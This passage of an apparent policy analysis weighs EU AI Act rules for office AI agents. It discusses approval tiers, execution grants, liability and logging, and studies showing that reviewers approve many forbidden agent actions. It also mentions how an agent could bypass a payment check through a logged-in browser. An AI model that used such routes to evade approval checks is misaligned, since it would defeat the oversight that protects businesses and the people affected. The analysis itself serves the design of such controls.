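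Dayos, a company that sells agents for office software, shows how such a rule might divide work between agents and people. It scored its own IT requests by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer checks some of them every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, without the agent. If a law imposed the same tiers, people would still have to approve or carry out about 40% of requests.

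The tiers also show how easily an action can be misclassified. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because they are "fully reversible", but puts permission changes in the highest. Granting an access request may well change someone's permissions, and an impostor who obtains a new password can copy files before the next review. The agent asks the user to confirm, but this doesn't protect against an impostor who is the user.

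Another problem is that people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reduces the number of requests by reading files without asking, asking once per session about edits, and remembering approved commands for a whole project unless one looks suspicious. This is sensible, but an approval that lasts for a whole project is a standing permission, and a law that required "approval" would have to specify whether it counts.

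IMDA recommends monitoring how often people reject requests and how quickly they answer. An approver who accepts two hundred payments in ten minutes is probably not checking them, although a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is performing well. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning that the approver may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. They also suggest reducing the pressure to approve quickly by letting the agent continue with any work that does not depend on the action awaiting approval. B could file last month's invoices while a manager reviews a doubtful one.

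A company can also approve a range of actions in advance. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this range a delegation envelope. An action falls inside it if it meets four conditions: it is what the user asked for, it rests on acceptable evidence, it follows the right procedure, and the agent has the authority to take it. Inside the envelope the agent acts alone, at the boundary it asks, and outside it refuses or refers the matter to somebody else. Since software often cannot be sure that all the conditions hold, the required confidence rises with the severity *R* of the action *a*:

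P(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

If the retailer required 95% confidence for a €180 payment and 99.9% for a €9,000 one, B would, at 98% confidence, pay the small bill and ask about the large one. People would then see fewer and more important requests. The scheme depends on a reliable confidence figure, but the paper is conceptual and does not show how to obtain one. A model's confidence may be just as high when it misreads an invoice as when it reads one correctly.

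Armesto and Kolb also address harm from combined actions. They require every step in a sequence to be inside its envelope and the whole sequence to meet a further condition, for example on total risk or on the separation of roles. Under separation of roles, an employee may be allowed to draft and approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Accountants have long used this rule against fraud, and it would stop B from approving its own invoices. Like any rule about sequences, it covers only the combinations that somebody has thought to forbid in advance.

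### Authorisation immediately before execution

An approval can become outdated before the agent acts. For example, the agent might correct the amount, or the supplier might withdraw the invoice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of a security company, therefore proposes a last check when every detail of the action is final. Software outside the model compares the exact action with the user's instructions, the applicable policies and the required evidence. If any evidence is missing, expired or contradictory, the action does not go ahead. If everything is in order, the software can issue a single-use grant that covers only this action and can expire.

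The scheme separates a basic policy from an organisation's own policy, which may add conditions but cannot remove or weaken any. A regulator could set the basic policy by law, for example by requiring a payee check for every payment an agent makes. A retailer could then add a lower spending limit but could not switch off the check.

Wu and colleagues built a small version for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that the software prevents double payment under those conditions, but only weak evidence of how it would perform with a working bank connection. The scheme also cannot establish that the evidence is true, that the recorded instructions match what the user wanted, or that the agent has no other route to the money. For example, B could bypass the check if it also had a browser in which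 an employee had logged in to the bank.

### One payment by configuration B

Suppose a law required software outside the model to check every payment an agent proposes, and a person to approve any payment above €1,000 or to a new account. No EU law contains this rule, but it combines parts of the proposals above. The cleaning company sends the retailer a bill for €1,840 with a new account number.

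B reads the bill and proposes a payment, stating the payee, account, amount and invoice number. The software then finds that the amount matches the order and is below B's limit of €10,000, but that the account is not the one on file. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* notes that EU payment providers, such as banks, must offer verification of payee, which tells the payer whether the name and account number belong together. In this case they match, but the payment still needs approval because it exceeds €1,000 and the account is new.

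A manager receives a short request with the amount, the payee and a warning that the account has changed. The manager should call the cleaning company on a number the retailer already had, not the one on the bill. The rule can require approval but can hardly guarantee that the manager makes the call. If the manager approves, the software issues a grant to pay €1,840 into that account, valid for one hour.

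Before the payment is made, the software compares it with the grant again. If B has read another e-mail and changed the account number, the two no longer match and the payment stops. If the connection fails and B tries again, the used grant prevents a second payment. The bank authenticates the payment under its own rules and checks it for fraud. Freshfields points out that many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payments as a sign of a stolen account, but an agent paying thirty bills in an afternoon produces the same pattern. The bank therefore needs to know that an agent is paying and within what limits.

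Finally, the software records the proposal, the results of the checks, the manager's decision and the bank's confirmation. It should also record payments it blocks, since repeated attempts to pay an unknown account may be the first sign of an attack. Some of this is personal data, so the GDPR limits how much the retailer may keep and for how long.

Each company's task would match what it controls. The software company would build the check so that the model could not bypass it, the retailer would set the limits and choose the approver, and the bank would verify the payee. Only the bank's task is already a legal duty. The added cost should be modest for a retailer that already requires a second signature on large payments, but a three-person shop might have nobody else available to approve them.

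The rule has two gaps. A fraudster who has taken over the cleaning company's mailbox and opened an account in a matching name would pass every automatic check, so only the phone call could reveal the fraud. If B split the bill into two payments of €920 to a known account, neither would need approval. A weekly limit per payee would catch this, as would adding up all payments on the same invoice.

IMDA describes a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a data privacy company, that uses a total of this kind. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the whole transfer and specifies which employees' records the agent may use. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent cannot leak salaries or bank details because it receives only reference numbers. This is probably the better design for work as regular as payroll. B could not work entirely this way because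 it has to read bills from anyone, in any format.

### Liability graded by the user's control

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by a European think tank, assigns responsibility according to how much control the user keeps. It concerns tort liability, so it mainly addresses who pays for harm after it occurs. The brief sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it decides and acts with little human involvement, and more of the liability moves to the developers. The brief is less clear about level 3, which it treats in one place as the start of the shift and in another as still the user's responsibility.

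The proposed rule for agents is based on the UK's law on automated vehicles. When a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is no longer liable for how it drives, and responsibility moves to the companies behind the technology. Insurers compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Interface expects a similar rule for agents to encourage developers to build in approval steps and emergency stops, because developers would face less liability for agents that leave the user in control.

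The comparison is weaker for an agent whose customer decides how much control to keep. If liability depended only on control, the retailer could shift liability to the software company by switching off the approvals for B's payments. Interface recognises this moral hazard and argues that users should remain responsible for choosing and supervising an agent carefully. A court could go further and ask who caused the lack of control. The retailer should bear most of the loss if it switched off a working approval step, and the software company should if it sold B without one.

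Grading agents by autonomy also gives job applicants little protection. C only advises a recruiter, so it would be assigned a low autonomy level and the retailer would be liable for an unfair ranking. But Interface notes that tort law often deals poorly with losses such as a missed job opportunity, and an applicant who never sees the ranking can hardly prove that it caused the loss.

The brief also suggests duties that would apply before any harm, including logs of an agent's decisions, formal risk assessments and a register or approval process for the most autonomous agents. It leaves these for further work, without the detail a law would need. By comparison, a British regulator must authorise an automated vehicle before its user can hand over control. No authority does this for office agents, so a retailer that lets B pay bills unsupervised relies on the seller's assurances and its own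 tests.

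## How accurately each classification can be applied and enforced

A rule that sends B's larger payments to a manager works only if somebody has graded the payment tool correctly and the manager reads the request. The purpose test depends just as much on the software company reading Annex III correctly. Researchers have measured parts of both, but there seems to be no study in which the same people classified the same agents by purpose and by action, so nobody can yet say which method produces fewer errors.

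### How well people and software apply the purpose test

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the AI Act's classification rules into a web questionnaire and tested it with employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven practitioners each classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched on a shared screen, and another 67 used the tool alone. The researchers saw people misread a term and end up in the wrong class but did not count how often, so the study gives no accuracy rate.

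Participants in the study struggled to decide whether their software was an "AI system" and whether it was a "safety component", a term that machinery law defines differently. When the tool asked about banned practices, several mistakenly considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with at least one question. Participants whose system had a clear purpose answered with more confidence, while those whose system had many functions often struggled, which suggests that general agents may also be hard to classify. Participants turned most often to definitions and worked examples. The Commission's draft guidelines, which came out after the study, supply many of both, so similar people might do better now.

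Experts can also disagree about how to classify a system. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts judged two open-source systems. All five considered one of them, a hiring tool, high-risk. The other system's class depended on a rule about biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical features). Three experts considered it high-risk, one thought it was banned and one could not tell. Gaps in the documentation made classification harder. The study's software looked for 44 facts about each system and could not establish 38 for one and 39 for the other. Two systems are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests that configuration C is an easy case.

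*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could assign AI systems to the Act's risk levels. The model, which could look up the Act's articles, classified 339 short descriptions of AI systems that another language model had written.

| Class | Descriptions | Share the software found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 0.87 |
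| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 0.85 |
| Limited (mainly transparency duties) | 84 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 0.45 |

The F1 score combines the share of a class that the software finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, and a perfect score is 1. The software put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in a stricter class. A company that relied on the software would rarely overlook a high-risk system but would often prepare for duties it does not have.

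Even the good scores overstate how well the software would classify real products. The instructions for the prohibited class called for scenarios that "clearly violate" a ban, and one result was a platform that uses hidden audio to make shoppers buy expensive products without noticing. No provider would describe its product like that. Every description also states the intended use, so the software never had to infer a general assistant's purpose from a manual and a few advertisements. The correct answers were taken from the instructions given to the first model, which wrote the descriptions, and Davvetas and colleagues accept that legal experts still need to check them. They also define the limited class partly by Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems.

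In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. This figure is often quoted, but the study concerned a draft of the Act, so it is not an error rate for the present law. Some of the uncertainty remains. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues mention a legal agent that analyses leases, which might come close to evaluating evidence for a court if a party uses it in litigation.

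### How consistently people and software grade actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on tools. Three people independently labelled 120 tools by what they can do (read, send, delete, spend and so on), how sensitive their data is, and whether they affect anything outside the user's own environment. Agreement was about 0.88 on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is high, especially since Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools.

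Software did less well. A language model labelled 100 tools it had not seen before, and its set of action labels exactly matched the human consensus for 69% of them. It agreed on the main action for 90%. Yan then simulated a user who forbids a whole category of action. The software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Yan also ran the labelling ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of them received different action labels between runs.

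All these labels are based on each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Nobody ran the tools, so both people and software would mislabel a tool that does more than described. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, which a dishonest supplier would have an incentive to write if a lower-risk label meant fewer duties.

Single actions seem harder to grade than tools. In human checks for *AURA-Eval*, people judging whether an agent's action was safe agreed 89% of the time, or 0.76 after correction for chance, and software matched the human label in 66 of 84 cases. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings of tool-call risk on a four-point scale matched exactly 91.5% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance, so it could be high because most calls were harmless. Counting ratings one point apart as agreement raises it only to 91.7%, so when raters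 disagreed, they nearly always differed by two points or more.

No one appears to have measured agreement on the more detailed scales, such as the twelve classes for banks or the five classes of reversibility. Even perfect agreement would not help with C, because these scales do not capture its unfair ranking.

### How carefully people review approval requests

There is more evidence on human approval of agents' actions, and most of it is discouraging. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request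 looks fine on its own.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact inputs | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

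More information clearly helped the volunteers. The last improvement is less certain, because the estimated difference from the full log ranges from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best design, roughly one in four forbidden requests got through. In an office, where far fewer than half of all requests are forbidden, reviewers would probably be less alert than the volunteers.

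Yan also ran an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these actions. In another group, software approved routine actions and referred the rest to people. The software correctly referred all seven, but people then approved 46% of them, so the failures in that group came from human review rather than classification.

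A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of 140 rules. This reduced requests per person from 18 to about 11, but participants still approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They did not read the requests more carefully because there were fewer of them, as supporters of a law requiring approval only for certain kinds of action would expect, though such a law would work in much the same way. But Yan counted anything outside the task as excessive, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved and few would call harmful. Without that call, the 40% falls to 32%. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

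People seem to become less careful with experience. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate proves little by itself, but a test of dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while software caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why software now does most of the checking, so it had an interest in the outcome.

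Other studies also suggest that people check agents' work less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Better code could explain some of that, but the reviewers' comments suggest that they were also checking less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is some support for treating those actions separately.

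Reviewers may miss an agent's mistakes without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. Some users don't review at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and automatic approval was on in 80 of those 105.

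A company can test its own approvers by planting known errors and seeing who catches them, which is one method in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The retailer could include a fake invoice with a wrong account number among B's requests once a month, provided the payment service is set to reject it. This would reveal more than the approval rate does. None of these studies covers a recruiter reading a ranked list, so how much the recruiter protects applicants from C's mistakes remains unmeasured.

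### What an inspector could examine

The two methods would send an inspector to different places.

| | Purpose-based rules | Action-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Manual, advertisements, technical documentation, conformity assessment | Tool list, permissions, approval settings, logs |
| Who holds it | Mostly the provider | Mostly the deployer and the suppliers of tools |
| When it exists | Before release | While the agent works |
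| What it can miss | How customers really use the system | What people do with the agent's answers |

Documents are easier to inspect because they exist before anything goes wrong and change slowly, but the provider writes them. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, no authority has to approve a high-risk system before release, and only a few kinds need an outside assessment. The provider of C would assess its own product. An inspector who reads the file learns what the provider tested, but not that a recruiter in one branch now rejects every candidate ranked below tenth.

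An agent's current permissions show only what it can do now. If the retailer removed D's access to payroll an hour before an inspection, the settings would look compliant, so the inspector also needs a dated record of permission changes.

National authorities will have strong powers to look for such things. Gardhouse and colleagues list access to documentation and datasets, unannounced visits, reverse engineering and, under certain conditions, access to source code. Authorities can also examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, or any system that presents a risk. But the AI Act does not require anyone to keep logs for B or D. An inspector who arrived after D had deleted a database might find only the records the retailer happened to keep. Nobody knows how well inspections will work for high-risk systems, because the requirements do not apply yet.

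### Oversight and logging duties

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

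These duties fit C fairly well while it only ranks applicants, since a recruiter can ignore the ranking. They would fit less well if C sent rejections. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that a stop button assumes the agent can stop in a safe state, and that its completed transactions may be impossible to undo. An agent halted halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse condition than if the agent had finished.

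Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out, which seems too pessimistic. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and its reference to their freedom to organise how they implement the provider's oversight measures implies that they must implement them. But neither article sets a standard for how well the overseer must perform, so a recruiter with the right training who approves everything in two seconds might satisfy the wording of both.

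Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems.

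That leaves open whether a log must show that an action was authorised. Hossain and colleagues describe most of the information such a log would need. The table applies their design to the earlier case in which B reveals one supplier's prices to another, and adds the permission in force at the time.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction, word for word | "Ask for a discount. Keep other suppliers' prices confidential." |
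| The permission in force | B may e-mail suppliers |
| The exact action | An e-mail to one supplier, with its text and attachment |
| Where the content came from | The attachment draws on the confidential price list |
| The approval | Who gave it, when, and what the screen showed |
| The result | Delivered |

Without the fourth entry, the log shows only an approved e-mail to an approved recipient. Software outside the agent should write the entries, because the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The software Hossain and colleagues built for this caught 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of forbidden effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. The software assumes that a new file may contain anything from the files used to make it, so it sometimes raises an alarm over a harmless summary. If part of the history is missing, it reports "unknown"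 rather than "allowed" or "forbidden". Inspectors should treat gaps in a log the same way.

C's log could show that the recruiter asked for a ranking and that C had permission to read the files, but the inspector could learn little from it about fairness. To find out whether C treats groups differently, the inspector would need to compare hundreds of applicants.

### The privacy cost of detailed logs

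A log of this kind can become a second copy of the data it is supposed to protect. If C's log contained every CV, an intruder could steal the applicants' details from the log instead of the recruitment database, and the retailer would have to delete them from both. The log also records what each manager approved and how many seconds it took, which is useful evidence of careless approval but also lets the retailer monitor its staff.

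Data protection law takes precedence over Article 19 of the AI Act on how long providers must keep logs, but this rule does not specify what a retailer should delete. As a compromise, the retailer could store a reference to each document with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that an inspector can check whether anyone has altered the file. However, once the retailer deletes the original CV, the hash cannot show what C read. The retailer could also keep full texts for a few weeks and the record of actions for longer, but some complaints would arrive after it had deleted the texts.

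Checking for discrimination can require even more sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. The 2026 amendment allows providers to use such data, under conditions, to find and correct bias. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this rule assumes a short test after which the provider deletes the data, but an agent that changes over time needs repeated tests. There seems to be no study of how much personal data agents' logs contain or how often it leaks, so regulators would have to set retention rules without these measurements.

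### Who would do the enforcing

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has also supervised systems that a developer builds on its own model. The software company uses someone else's model, so a national authority would supervise C. If the model's developer sold an identical recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) indicates that the procedure for such cases was still a draft in November 2026.

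Few staff are available to enforce either classification. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had asked for 100 in the safety unit, and eight think tanks have since called for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. METR, a private organisation, employs about 30 people solely to test advanced models, mainly for dangers from agents. It pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while senior technical posts at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000.

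The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

National authorities matter more for the office agent, and many are behind schedule. Member states had to name a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which body it was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report that cites a European Parliament briefing. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts, and those staff would also have to run a help desk and a supervised test environment for companies.

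AI Founders predicts that enforcement will depend on complaints for now, which seems likely with so few staff. This would work poorly for both classifications. An applicant who never sees C's ranking has little basis for a complaint. If D deletes a database, the retailer will know, but it may not report the incident because it wants to avoid an inspection. Action-level rules would add to the workload, because permissions change far more often than product descriptions. An authority could automate some checks, for example by having companies submit their tool lists in a standard format, but EU law has no such format.

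### Unfinished standards and voluntary disclosure

Inspectors also lack agreed criteria, because most of the standards are unfinished. The most relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft that had not gone to public consultation. To save time, the European standards bodies decided that six of the most delayed drafts could skip the usual final vote if the consultation vote was positive, and they aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

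The draft standard on logging must cover systems that carry out many steps on their own, so it could specify what a log entry for an agent's action should contain. Even a finished standard may leave much for the provider to decide. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but doesn't set the level a system must reach before it can be sold. The Future Society, the think tank where two of them work, expects the standards to address risks from agents inadequately.

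Until the requirements apply, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, collects public information on 30 widely used agents and finds that most developers say little about safety, testing or effects on society. A retailer that wants to know how often an office agent deletes the wrong file therefore usually has to ask the seller or run its own tests.

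## Ways to combine purpose-based and action-based rules

A law could combine the two approaches by imposing duties on an agent if it has a purpose listed in Annex III or if it can take a high-risk action. Suppose that "high-risk action" means moving money, permanently deleting data or changing who has access to something. The table below compares this combined rule with each trigger alone, again assuming that the software company describes each configuration clearly and narrowly. The table leaves out duties under other laws.

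| Configuration | Purpose only | Action only | Either trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: calendars and documents | Catches nothing. Misses private facts that A infers from permitted files. Nobody has to act. | Same result | Same result |
| B: also e-mail and payments | Catches nothing. Misses wrong payments and leaks. Nobody has to act. | Catches wrong payments. Misses leaks by e-mail. The software company builds payment limits and the retailer sets them. | As under action only |
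| C: also ranking applicants | Catches unfair rankings. Misses harm from uses the provider did not foresee. The software company tests for bias and recruiters oversee C. | Catches nothing. Misses unfair rankings. Nobody has to act. | As under purpose only |
| D: also administrator rights | Catches nothing. Misses erased data and new access rights. Nobody has to act. | Catches deletions and changes of access. Misses other harmful commands, such as shutting down the web shop. The software company builds limits and approval steps, and the retailer sets them. | As under action only |

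"Catches" here means only that somebody has a duty to deal with the risk, since a manager can still approve a fraudulent payment. The combined rule covers three configurations, while the purpose rule covers one and the action rule covers two. It still misses what A infers and what B gives away by e-mail. The regulator could add e-mails to outsiders to the list of high-risk actions, but this would bring most office agents under the rule, and a person approving B's e-mail might not notice that a price came from a confidential list.

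An either-or rule misses only the systems that both of its parts miss, but it also includes every harmless system that either part includes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and that each rule alone misses 40% of the dangerous agents and wrongly includes 10% of the harmless ones. If the two rules' errors are independent, combining them reduces the number of missed agents from 20 to 8 but raises the number of harmless agents with unnecessary duties from 95 to about 180. In practice, the combination might miss fewer dangerous agents than if the errors were independent, because the purpose rule and the action rule tend to fail on different agents. But much of the unnecessary work would fall on companies whose agents do only minor tasks, such as buying stamps.

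### Different duties for different triggers

The burden depends on the duties, which can differ for each trigger. C's provider should check whether its test data resemble the people who apply and whether C ranks equally qualified applicants alike. A spending limit would not help those applicants. D should have access to as few systems as possible, require a person's approval before it permanently deletes anything, and keep a reliable log. These measures would do much more to protect the payroll than more representative training data would.

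It would be excessive to require technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for B just because it pays the cleaning company. A payment limit and an approval step for large amounts would cost much less. If C could also close applicants' accounts, it would meet both triggers, and both sets of duties would apply.

The duties would also have to begin at different times. The software company knows C's purpose before the sale and can test C then. The duty to limit and supervise D would have to begin when the retailer grants administrator rights, which may be long after the sale.

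Providers would try to stay below any threshold. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns of "risk hacking", in which companies use their control over how risk is measured to get their systems into a lower class. If the duties began at payments of €1,000, many agents would probably come with a limit of €999. This is less of a problem than providers carefully rewriting their brochures, because the limit reduces how much money the agent can lose with each payment. The regulator would mainly have to deal with bills split into smaller payments and make sure that the duties begin as soon as a customer raises the limit.

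### Either-or tests already in the AI Act

The EU wrote a test of this kind into the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material, or by selling one without reasonable and adequate safeguards if its design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

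A similar rule for D would prevent a company from selling an administrator agent that foreseeably deletes unrelated data, unless the company had built in adequate safeguards. A tester can give an image generator the same request a hundred times and count the forbidden pictures, but D might delete the wrong database once in ten thousand repairs, which is too rare to reproduce reliably. A rule for agents would probably have to depend on what the agent has permission to do, not on how reliably the harm occurs.

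The amended definition of a safety component also combines purpose and effect. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency normally does not qualify, but a new paragraph in Article 6 includes it if its failure would endanger health and safety. These rules do not cover D, because the definition matters mainly for physical products and critical infrastructure.

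### Adding uses to Annex III

*Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III by delegated act, without a new law, on two conditions. The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of systems already on the list.

Article 7's criteria for comparing risks seem well suited to agents. They include the nature and amount of the data a system uses, how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override a decision that might cause harm. The Commission must also consider how easily somebody can correct or reverse the outcome, and outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. By these criteria, D would probably rank well above a calendar assistant.

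However, the criteria apply only to systems in one of the eight areas, and none of these areas covers paying a retailer's suppliers or maintaining its servers. B would also be unlikely to meet the condition on risk, since a wrong payment mostly costs the retailer money.

The Commission could do more about agents that work within an area listed in Annex III. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* describes the entries in Annex III as covering a system's capability, its deployer and the people it affects, as well as its purpose. So the Commission could perhaps add agents that can change access rights at operators of critical digital infrastructure, or agents that administer personnel records. The entry on personnel records would cover D if the software company sold it to manage the payroll system, but not if the company sold it to maintain servers and it only happened to have access to the payroll.

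A rule for every agent with payment or administrator rights would therefore need new legislation. EU treaty law supports this conclusion, because a delegated act may supplement or amend only non-essential elements of a law. A new basis for the high-risk class, independent of the eight areas, seems essential.

Even an addition within the Commission's powers would take time. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. It is also unclear when the power begins. The 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, along with the other high-risk rules, but under Article 97 the Commission has held the power since 1 August 2024. This conflict may matter little in practice, because a use added earlier would still not create high-risk duties before December 2027.

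### The yearly review and the review in 2028

The amendment left Articles 7 and 112 unchanged. According to the European Commission's online copy, *Article 112*, the Commission must assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need amending, and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also evaluate whether to extend Annex III's existing areas or add new ones.

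The European Commission presents the yearly review as a way to keep the list of uses current as new risks appear. For B and D, the 2028 review matters more, because it can consider a new area. But it leads only to a report and perhaps a proposal, which the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt. If they waited for the 2028 review, the high-risk requirements would have applied to C for eight months before anyone formally proposed a new area for D.

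Neither review has an agreed way to compare risks. Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risks, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* finds no specific method for calculating risk in official documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The paper argues that the Act implies an assessment should start with the severity of harm. That approach would presumably help the case for regulating D, because an assessor could not dismiss the loss of a payroll database merely as unlikely.

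The legislature can act before 2028. The Parliament and the Council adopted the 2026 amendment on 8 July, less than six months after the EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on it on 20 January. But that law mostly postponed and simplified duties, and companies strongly supported it. A new duty for every business that lets an agent pay its bills would probably take longer to adopt.

### Standards and a revised Code of Practice

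Standards could make the existing requirements more useful for agents without any change to the Act. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15. A standard for Article 9, on risk management, could require a provider to list its agent's tools and test dangerous combinations of them. A standard for Article 14, on human oversight, could specify which actions need a person's approval. A standard for Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, could require software outside the model to enforce permissions.

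This would also combine purpose and action, since purpose would determine whether the requirements apply and the agent's possible actions would determine how strict they are in practice. C would then need stronger safeguards once it could send rejections. This approach fits the Act well because Article 9 already requires measures that match a system's particular risks. But these standards would not bind providers of B or D. The Act encourages those providers to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily, and a large retailer could insist on it in a contract, but a three-person shop is unlikely to have enough influence over its supplier to do the same.

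The amendment adds two provisions on how companies can show compliance, but neither concerns tools or permissions. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law at the same time. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act also now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This could save C's provider a second assessment, but the provision doesn't cover whether C uses its tools sensibly when nobody is attacking it.

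A revised Code of Practice could affect B and D through the model they share. Faroldi wants the Code to distinguish agents from systems that produce an answer and stop. Filtering inputs and outputs may be enough for those systems, but Faroldi would have developers of agents also test whole sequences of actions, check that an agent's goals do not drift, and build models that can recognise legal rules and act on them. Testing sequences is the most practical of these proposals because developers can already do it, whereas nobody can yet verify that a model accepts a rule.

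Gardhouse and Oueslati also find that the Code gives no guidance on safeguards against harm from interactions between agents, although it recognises that such harm can arise even if no single output is harmful. The Code also leaves open whether model developers are responsible for this harm. A revision could settle both points for the companies that have signed, which Gardhouse and colleagues put at 24, but not for Meta, which has refused. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. A better Code would therefore remain voluntary, and it would still not require the retailer to limit D's permissions.

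### Clarifying the Act through guidance

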